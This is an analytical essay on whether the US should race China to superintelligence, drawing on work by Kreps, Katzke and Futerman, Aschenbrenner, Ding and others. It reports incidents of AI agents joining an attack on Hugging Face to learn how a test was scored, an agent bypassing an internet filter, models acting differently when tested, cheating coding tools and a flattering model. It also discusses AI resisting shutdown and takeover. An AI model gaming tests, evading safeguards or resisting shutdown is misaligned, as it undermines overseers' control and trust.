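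But stopping the factories would be a slow way to stop the leader. American companies' compute would stop growing, but they would keep the chips they already had, and an intelligence explosion that relied mainly on better software might continue. China would also suffer badly from the war. AI alone therefore seems an unlikely reason for an invasion. The greater worry is that AI would add to the fear in a crisis that began for other reasons, because each side would know that its position in AI depended on the outcome.

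### Could a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make war less likely. She thinks crises between great powers come mostly from uncertainty about each other's abilities, intentions and limits. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other's plans and faced repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. By her account, the most dangerous time would be the long period before AGI, when countries all expect a transformative technology but don't know how close their rivals are to it. Shortening that period would leave less time for a disastrous mistake.

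She also thinks AGI could help governments understand each other once it existed. It could model, for example, how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or how likely a clash between proxies was to escalate. Rival governments could build separate systems and agree on common ways of testing them, so that their forecasts started from similar assumptions. Governments that expected roughly the same consequences from a move would be less likely to end up in a war neither wanted.

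Kreps recognises that such systems could make mistakes or amplify their users' errors, and that governments might trust them too much. She wants militaries to test them early and agree on how to respond when they fail.

Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, the amount of compute in use and similar signs. She accepts that this is hard, because a state that reveals its progress can lose out to one that hides it. A race makes it harder, because the leader has more reason to hide its progress the faster it moves and the more it expects to gain from being first. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the RAND collection, sees speed as a danger because it encourages companies to cut corners and makes international crises more likely.

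Openness about progress can also make an attack more likely. China would have less reason to attack if it discovered that an American project was further from superintelligence than it had feared. But if it discovered that the project was nearly finished, it would have more reason to attack, and d in the calculation above would rise from 30% to 80%. Openness is therefore much safer when it comes with some assurance about what the leader will do with its AI.

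The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A year later, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Experts still disagree about whether it did, so the announcement did little to help foreign governments judge how close the United States is to a decisive advantage.

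## How racing weakens control of the system and of its owners

A country that builds superintelligence first can still lose in two ways, even if no rival attacks it along the way. Its operators can lose control of the system, or its citizens can lose control of the few people who command it. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe three barriers that the winner of a race must get past in turn: war, loss of control of the system and loss of its own form of government.

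*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a short version of their argument, goes too far in concluding that these barriers make winning "nearly impossible". Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a country with an 80% chance of getting past each barrier would still win about half the time. But a measure that helps with one barrier can make the others harder to pass. For example, if a government hid its project to avoid an attack, fewer researchers could check the system and fewer officials would know who was in charge of it.

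### Why fast progress makes control harder

Developers can end up with an AI whose goals differ from the ones they intended. During training, they reward behaviour that looks right, but Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The difference may not show until people use the system in new situations. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage gives an everyday example from 2025, when AI coding tools sometimes wrote code that looked like a solution but didn't solve the problem.

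Tests catch some of these failures, but frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently during one. A much more capable system might also be hard to switch off, because it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. It wouldn't have to be conscious or hostile to do this, because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources.

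Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race should be especially worried about losing control of the system. A system that could overpower every foreign military could also overpower the military of the country that built it, so the harm from losing control grows with the military advantage the system provides. Losing control of a weaker system would be less dangerous, but there would also be less reason to race for one.

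They think a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. To gain one, the leader's AI would have to beat its rivals' AI and armies, which would probably take a very rapid jump in capability, perhaps through AI that improves itself. Methods that control today's AI may not work on a system many times more capable, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

The point about harm is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood depends on whether safety research can speed up along with the rest of AI development. Supporters of racing have some reason to think it can, since more capable models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study and can do some of the research.

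Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that speed still reduces the safety work done at each stage. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to contribute to safety research before the next one replaces it. The developer would have to put twice as much labour into safety to make up for this, but competition encourages it to put in less. If it doubled its pace and cut safety's share of its labour from 20% to 10%, it would do a quarter as much safety work at each stage.

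Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares how capable a developer's AI is with the most capable AI the developer could handle safely. When the AI exceeds that limit, the developer has to hold back. Much safety research is meant to detect when this happens, by testing for dangerous abilities or looking for hidden goals. A developer that will keep going regardless of the results gains little from running the tests.

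### What companies have done under pressure

Brundage argued in 2025 that competition was already making companies cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

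Brundage pointed out that if companies had simply become better at testing, they should have released models with fewer obvious faults. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users caught several coding tools cheating. This evidence is only suggestive, because newer models do more and so have more ways to go wrong.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly what the Armstrong model of racing would predict, since the leader in that model can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

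METR's investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, apparently in large part to find out how their test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. A leading company had therefore lost track of what its own systems were doing, although this doesn't show that competition was the reason.

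OpenAI then slowed down. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that OpenAI stopped that run and promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model.)

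OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic made smaller changes, halting outside hacking tests and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

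These decisions are good evidence that leading companies can slow down during a race without a law forcing them to. But the pauses came after things had gone wrong, and they were short. By November OpenAI had announced GPT-6.2 Astra. Stopping for many months while competitors carried on would be much harder.

Brundage expects corner-cutting to become more dangerous as armed forces adopt AI. One of his fears is a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which two sides' automated systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before commanders understand what is happening. People could lose control in this way even if every system followed its operators' instructions exactly. Brundage wants common safety standards, ways to check that everyone follows them and rewards for taking part. He notes that neither the United States nor China would benefit if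 the other lost control of its AI.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous, but he concludes that the United States should try to get further ahead. In Situational Awareness, he writes that the country could use part of a healthy lead to make its systems safe, for instance by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or moving much of its compute to safety research. He thinks there would be time for this with a two-year lead but none with a two-month lead.

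The United States leads by four to eight months, not two years, so a six-month stop would use up most or all of its lead. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to protect their secrets much better as well as go faster, and better security could lengthen the lead without taking any time away from safety work.

The leader would also need to know how long its lead was, and estimates can differ by half a year, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an American government relied on CAISI's estimate of eight months and paused development for four, it would fall behind if DeepSeek's estimate of two months was right. A government worried about this would probably plan for the shorter lead and spend less time on safety.

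The lead over China is also hard to use for safety because it belongs to the country, while companies make most of the decisions. An American company that stopped for six months could fall behind other American companies well before a Chinese one caught up. Using the national lead for safety would require government action or an agreement between companies.

Even a long and well-measured lead helps only if whoever holds it uses it to work on safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never got the promised compute. That same year, the American lead over China reached 14 months, the longest Epoch AI has measured. The pauses of 2026 are more encouraging, because OpenAI gave up several weeks for safety when the lead was much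 shorter.

Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner also assumed the US government would care about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend, although in September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord with six companies that covers internal controls and outside audits.

Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead would make it easier to be cautious. But a country that races to get one gives up safety work now in return for time later, with no guarantee that its leaders will use that time well.

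### Who would command the system?

If superintelligence gave a state a decisive advantage over other states, whoever controlled the superintelligence would have a similar advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman say this could be a company, the head of a project or part of the national security establishment. They think such an advantage would make a successful coup far more likely.

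Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the help of many soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with an obedient robot army, but such an army would remove this protection in a democracy too. AI Frontiers asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled superintelligence, or how courts could enforce rulings against it. It adds that a single corrupt official or successful hacker could end democratic rule.

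Katzke and Futerman base this argument on a decisive advantage over other states, but a smaller advantage might be enough. Nuclear submarines may protect China from an American superintelligence, but Congress and the courts have no such deterrent. An AI that couldn't overcome another country's nuclear deterrent might still help a small group take over its own country, so this danger remains even if Fearon is right about deterrence. But the group would first have to get its AI into weapons, police forces or government computers, which would take time and give others a chance to notice.

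Competition between American companies offers some protection against a seizure of power, because several of them have powerful models and people who used one company's AI to seize power might face opponents using another's. A single national project like the one the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended could end the race between these companies and the corner-cutting that comes with it, but it would also give fewer people control of the most powerful AI.

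One proposed safeguard is to build limits into the AI. Katzke and Futerman say it would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This works only if the operators can't retrain the AI to ignore those principles, so someone else has to check that they haven't. Brundage describes hardware that could confirm that certain properties of an AI system haven't changed, without revealing the system's secrets. He discusses it for international agreements, but it might also help within a country. Independent evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), could also look for signs that a company was removing the limits.

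This safeguard is in tension with keeping control of the system. A perfectly obedient AI is less likely to act on its own but more useful for a coup. If developers teach it to refuse some orders, they have to choose those orders well, because it might also refuse when they try to correct a mistake.

Deciding who should command such a system, and what it should refuse to do, also requires laws and public debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better AI can help with these only to a limited extent, because legislatures and other institutions need time to adjust. A race shortens that time, and the secrecy around it keeps the public from knowing what the issues are.

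### If loss of control is unlikely

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority thought power-seeking AI would probably not emerge by 2043, though 40% gave it at least an even chance. Fearon doubts that we can usefully define a superintelligence that we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

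Others hope that a superintelligence would be good. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea that it might adopt the values we would hold if we were impartial and perfectly rational. They reply that philosophers disagree about whether all intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and that an AI might recognise what is right without acting on it.

A more practical reason for optimism is that weaker systems may reveal problems while people can still fix them. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is an example. But people have to notice the warnings and act on them, and racing leaves less time for both.

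If the optimists are right, much of the case against racing still stands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

1. A misaligned AI takes over.
2. People use an obedient AI to seize power and abuse it.
3. A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid change disrupts one part of society after another until the whole collapses.
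5. Competition leads people to hand over more and more power to AI, even though each system does what its users want.

War, the abuse of power, social collapse and a gradual handover of control could all happen without a misaligned AI. The last two are more speculative, but Katzke and Futerman describe war and the abuse of power as barriers to winning the race. Solving the control problem could even make the abuse of power more likely, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably obeys.

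Reliable control would, however, weaken the argument that both sides should want to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with a table of payoffs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of the numbers:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **A state holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A state races** | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They lower the payoff when both states race because of the extra danger, and the payoff for racing alone because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, because a state now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

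Restraint can be the better choice only if mutual restraint is worth more to a state than racing alone. The paper gives two reasons to think it is. Racing is dangerous even for a state that races alone, and cooperation has benefits of its own. If the danger lowered the payoff from racing alone by one point, or the benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint by one point, a state would do better to hold back as long as it was more than 50% confident that its rival would too.

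Racing alone is less dangerous for a state if it can control its AI. In the earlier example, where losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is above 10%. If the chance is only 1%, each would rather win alone, unless it is afraid enough of war or of a coup at home. Fear of a coup won't restrain leaders who expect to command the system themselves.

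## How sector-specific AI builds national power

A country might gain more from AI by using it well throughout its economy and armed forces than by reaching AGI first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-developed argument for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that used new technologies most widely, even when others led in inventing them.

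### How a technology spreads through an economy

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They keep improving for decades, have uses in almost every industry and deliver their full benefits only when other things change around them. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explains that technologies have an impact only when they reach the people who could use them, which for a general-purpose technology means people across nearly the whole economy.

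Electricity is the standard example of how long this takes. Factories used to have one big steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. This also required better machine tools, central power stations and engineers who understood the new system. The first industrial dynamos (generators) date from the 1870s, but according to Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

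Ding thinks the spread of a technology depends above all on what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply it. On this theory, a country needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones. Examples of skill infrastructure include the evening lectures that mechanics' institutes held during the First Industrial Revolution and the computer science degrees that universities were offering by the third.

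If Ding is right, a lead in using AI should last much longer than a lead in building it. Chinese companies match the best American models within four to eight months, but no country can train a million engineers or reorganise its factories in that time.

### What the historical cases can prove

Ding tests his theory against an older one, which says that a country rises by dominating the most innovative new industries.

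| Industrial revolution | Country that gained most | What it spread more widely than its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| First | Britain | Mechanised production |
| Second | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Third | United States | Computers |

The American cases are the better tests because the two theories predict different winners in them. Germany had the leading chemists and chemical industry of the late 19th century, yet the United States pulled ahead in productivity. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did.

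These cases are good evidence that leading in invention isn't enough. They don't show that invention is unimportant, since the United States also invented much of the computer technology it spread so well. Three industrial revolutions are also very few to build a theory on, although Ding adds a statistical comparison of how computers spread in a larger group of countries.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains further criticisms from other scholars and a reply from Ding. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that the challenge was real because in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%.

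The 85% and 71% figures can't come from the same measure. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American GDP per person its economy would have been only a little over 40% as large. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates, and the yen was very strong at the time. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, though it doesn't explain why Japan then grew by less than 1% a year for three decades. Kang blames that on a reluctance to reform the economy, but this reluctance could also have slowed the spread of computers, so Japan's case alone can't show which explanation is right.

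Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many technical fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. The problem is less serious for AI, since people already use the same models to write software, summarise medical records and prove theorems.

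Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a more practical criticism. They ask which kinds of training work, judged by something other than the country's success. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify this, so a minister who accepts his theory still has to guess which courses to pay for.

Ding concludes in his book that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because its AI engineers are more widely distributed through the economy. He thinks American leaders worry too much about inventions leaking to China and should avoid driving away the Chinese students who add to that pool of engineers.

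### What electricity did for armies

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the theory to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen a military over decades, both through many separate improvements and by making the country's factories more productive.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telegraphs and radio, and let a ship fire its guns together from one central control. It also helped factories mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute surges like this to cheap electricity, although wartime budgets must have contributed a lot too.

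Most people at the time expected something more dramatic. In 1911 an American magazine imagined waves of electricity that would destroy everything for hundreds of miles. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and led efforts to electrify the US military, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, warships could hardly function without it. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

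Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which didn't. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists, bought more electricity than anyone else in the country and, in 1904, was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But when the First World War began, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their detailed marching orders, so the Germans could read them. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Russian industry had relied on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers, and it couldn't make them when the war stopped imports.

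Ding and Dafoe use submarines, which have few uses outside a navy, to check whether Russia was simply bad at new technology. Russia had 18 of them before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones. This makes it less likely that a backward military culture explains the failure with electricity, but general poverty still could. A poor country can build a few good submarines by concentrating its best engineers in one place, which doesn't work for a technology that every unit needs. So we can't tell from this comparison whether Russia lacked an electrical industry in particular or modern industry in general.

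Some scholars, including Drezner, had argued that commercial technologies spread quickly, which narrows the gaps between countries. Ding and Dafoe respond that a country that has bought a dynamo still has much to do before its army is electrified. In much the same way, a country that has downloaded an open-weight model still has much to do before it can put the model to wide use.

If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s, by one estimate. AI hacking is already ahead of that schedule, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July 2026. Hacking likely came first because software can spread without new factories. Logistics, weapons production and officer training will probably take longer.

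### Spreading general models

Most people who favour sector-specific AI want to use general models in more places. In August 2025, Eric Schmidt and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and "bypassing crucial opportunities to use the technology that already exists", as quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025). Five months earlier, Schmidt had co-written the paper on deterring rivals from seizing AI dominance. The two positions are compatible, since a government can treat superintelligence as a serious threat and still think its companies should pay more attention to customers.

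"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, provides the economic reasoning. They compare AI with electricity and don't use "normal" to mean unimportant (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe their thesis as a weak claim, that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

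A presentation by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the stages a technology goes through. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is a product. People first use the product to make simple apps, and later change how they work to suit what it can do. Each stage has its own delays, so a breakthrough at OpenAI may not change much in an Ohio warehouse for some time. Nor can we tell from a model's better test score whether anyone has a more useful product.

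Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND turned similar ideas into a national strategy in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, list five races between the United States and China:

1. to build the best models
2. to use AI in the military and intelligence agencies
3. to use it throughout the economy while managing the disruption
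4. to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries rely on
5. to the bottom, in which both sides neglect safety

They think the United States leads narrowly in building models and is weaker in everything else. They want both countries to avoid the last race, but they would still help AI companies get more computing power and electricity, and they support export controls. Their plan therefore adds diffusion to the race for AGI and leaves open what to give up if there isn't enough money for both.

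Factory automation is Kahl and Mitre's main example of where the United States has fallen behind. A general model could help a factory plan production, spot faults or instruct its robots. They want tax credits and grants to support this kind of automation, partly because China already has "dark factories" that run without workers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites an International Federation of Robotics figure that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations.

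That figure is a poor measure of AI adoption, since a robot can weld the same joint all day without AI. It also seems to contradict Ding's view that the United States is better placed, but Ding looks mainly at software skills and how many businesses use digital technology. Most Americans work in services, where these matter more than robots. But factories would matter a great deal in a long war, as they did when Britain was building 30,000 aeroplanes a year.

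### Building narrow tools instead

Anthony Aguirre opposes building superhuman general systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He accepts a highly intelligent tool for one job, or a general assistant that can't act on its own. He would enforce this distinction by limiting the computing power that companies can use to train and run a model.

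*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban AI that improves AI, and systems whose abilities their developers can't bound in advance. The "narrow" in the title describes humanity's route to safety rather than the AI, so some fairly general systems could still be legal.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 shows how useful a narrow tool can be. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, while finding the shape by experiment can take a laboratory months. It can't write an email or pursue a plan of its own, so losing control of it isn't a concern. DeepMind has published more than 200 million of its predictions for anyone to use.

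AlphaFold also shows the limits of this approach as a source of national power. Because its predictions are free, they help every country with biologists and drug companies, and Britain, where DeepMind is based, gets only a share of the benefit. DeepMind could also train the system on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and few other fields have such a good collection of correct answers.

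A government can start promoting the use of general models now, whatever its rivals do. But this doesn't slow the development of more powerful systems, and it gives the companies that build them more customers. Aguirre's approach deals with that danger directly, but few countries will give up general systems unless they trust their rivals to do the same.

### What adoption has produced so far

The Census Bureau found that 22% of US firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% when it asked the same question eight months earlier, which is a rate of about six percentage points a year. Electric motors' share of the power installed in American factories rose from just under 5% in 1899 to 55% in 1919, or 2.5 points a year. AI seems to be spreading faster, but the measures are very different. A firm counts as using AI even if it only asks a chatbot to tidy up its emails, whereas the figure for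 motors reflects how much work they could do.

*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This is disappointing for investors, but profit is an imperfect guide to national power. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them all to cut prices, which would make the country richer without making the firms more profitable.

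The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured output more directly. According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the work needed for a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls from 1 to

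(1 − c) + c/2.8

For releases to rise by 30%, this has to equal 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so c is about 36%. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix what went wrong. The real process is messier than this calculation, and 180% was the largest increase the economists found, but faster coding isn't enough by itself.

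This evidence fits both Ding's theory, which predicts a long wait while firms reorganise, and the theory that AI isn't very useful to most firms. If Ding is right, firms that redesign their work around AI should increasingly outperform firms that merely buy it, and software releases should begin to catch up with coding output. If several years pass without these changes, his explanation will become less convincing.

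### Would one general system beat all the narrow ones?

A general system might one day outperform the best tool in every sector. A country that had spent ten years building separate tools for medicine, farming and engineering would fall behind in all three if a rival built such a system.

This is a serious problem for Aguirre's approach if his limits don't bind everyone. It matters much less to a country that spreads general models, because its firms can replace the old model with the new one and keep their trained staff, data and most of their software. The general system would also have to be worth its price, as Stokes points out.

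A third possibility is that general systems will use the narrow ones. A general agent can run AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure, just as a biologist does. Narrow tools would then remain valuable, but the country with the best general agents might benefit most from them.

A country can settle whether specialised AI is a safe investment by comparing the best general and specialised systems on the same real jobs, at the same cost, each time a new frontier model comes out. The investment is safe if specialised systems stay ahead wherever there is good data to train them on, but not if general models overtake them in one field after another without specialised training.

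### Could AGI spread itself?

An AGI could write the software that connects it to a company's systems, teach the staff and suggest a better way to organise the work, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and so drives its own adoption. If it is, waiting for decades of training and reorganisation would be a bad strategy. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mostly because people want it to be true.

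Ding isn't persuaded that AGI is about to upset his theory. He has worked on these topics since 2017 and says, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". This is a fair reason to distrust forecasts, but a weaker argument now that the best models can do far more than those of 2017, whether or not they count as AGI.

A better reason to expect slow adoption is that many of the delays have nothing to do with intelligence. A hospital has to know who is liable when an AI makes a mistake. A factory has to wait for machines to arrive. Managers may resist a system that reduces their authority, as naval officers did with radio, and even a very intelligent AI won't necessarily persuade them. However, Ding and Dafoe note some evidence that the wait for productivity gains has shortened with each new general-purpose technology.

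The next few years should provide a good test. Researchers can measure the delay between when a model can first do a job and when most firms in the industry use AI for it. If that delay shrinks quickly with each generation of models, and firms see gains without years of reorganisation, better models are enough to spread AI. If the delay stays about the same while the models improve enormously, Ding is right about what holds countries back.

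### Dependence on someone else's model

A country can use AI in every hospital and factory and still depend on a foreign company for the underlying model. According to Foreign Affairs, US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. A model's owner can raise its price or withdraw it, possibly under pressure from its own government. Russia faced a similar risk with imported electrical transformers and lost its supply when it most needed them.

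Open-weight models offer some protection, because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer decides. Such models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones. But running them for a whole economy takes a lot of chips, which few countries make. Some smaller states hope to gain bargaining power by specialising in something AI companies can't do without.

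A government can measure how much this dependence matters. It could run some of its hospitals and offices on models and data centres that it controls, and compare the results with those that use the best foreign model. If the difference is small, it can buy foreign AI and keep its own systems as insurance. If the difference is large, advising the country to focus only on adoption means advising it to rely on whoever owns the frontier models.

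The answer will also vary by use. The Cipher Brief says the US military doesn't need the latest or best frontier model, only one that suits the task and has passed its tests. That sounds right for scheduling repairs but wrong for hacking, where the best models can do things that slightly weaker ones can't do at all, as the Chrome tests showed.

### Narrow weapons can be dangerous too

Narrow AI can also threaten peace. An AI that could only find submarines would threaten nuclear deterrence more directly than a general assistant that could pass every university exam. Narrow systems alone could also cause the "flash war" that Brundage fears.

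Putting AI into weapons can become a race of its own. McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale is the real tiebreaker between the United States and China. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point about armed forces, and complains that the American military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. Some of that time is surely wasted, but some of it goes to testing whether the system works. A military afraid of falling behind has the same reason to skip those tests as a company racing to AGI.

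Whether a narrow system makes war more likely depends on how it affects an opponent's confidence. The most useful evidence would come from sea trials that test whether submarines can still hide, and from exercises that measure how much time commanders have left to decide and how automated systems respond to false alarms. Governments will keep most of those results secret, so outsiders may have to judge by how rivals react, as they can with Russia's response to American missile defence.

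## What China is pursuing

An American president who decided against building superintelligence would want to know whether China would build it instead. China's published plans are mostly about putting AI into factories, hospitals, shops and government offices. But several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and in 2026 some of them began to talk about AI that improves itself. There is little sign of a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. But China would struggle to run one even if it wanted to, because it is short of advanced chips, so its intentions are hard to judge from its behaviour.

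### The AI Plus initiative

China's main policy on using AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it in August 2025 to get ministries and local governments to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. Some of the measures are quite detailed, such as encouraging universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

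The best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council doesn't explain what these are percentages of, and Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy essay, finds the measure unclear. Smart devices include cars, phones, computers, home devices and wearables. If everyone with an AI-equipped phone counts, China could reach 70% as people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works. If the figure means the share of firms that hand real work to AI agents, 70% by 2027 would be extremely fast.

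AGI doesn't appear in the policy. On models, the State Council asks for better basic theory, more efficient training and "multi-path technology exploration", or trying several technical approaches at once. It also wants breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. Those would help in a race to AGI as much as they would help with deployment.

AI Plus supports general models as well as narrow AI. A follow-up policy on manufacturing, translated by CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University), aims to get three to five general-purpose large models into wide use in factories, alongside specialised models for every industry.

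China's Communist Party and cabinet recommitted to AI Plus in guidelines issued on 9 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), they also warned officials against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, and said they would hold officials accountable for major losses. This gives provincial governors good reason not to gamble their budgets on local AGI projects. But the central government might want to stop duplicate projects in order to concentrate money on a few, so the warning isn't clear evidence that China isn't racing to AGI.

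### Half a sentence about AGI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, China's most important planning document, covers 2026 to 2030. The legislature passed it on 12 March 2026. Unlike AI Plus, the plan mentions AGI or something close to it. It encourages innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in the English translation by EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. A separate list of science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

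The Chinese wording is a little weaker than the translation because it has no word for "actively". An online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes it as 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". One participant points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

Readers disagree about what 通用人工智能 means. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) translates it as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. A participant in an online discussion says the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" is a better translation. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes the Chinese goal as software that can cope with new situations more independently and may or may not resemble human intelligence.

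This matters because today's chatbots are already general-purpose AI. A government could look for ways to improve them without expecting a machine that can do most of what people do, let alone one that would let it dominate other countries.

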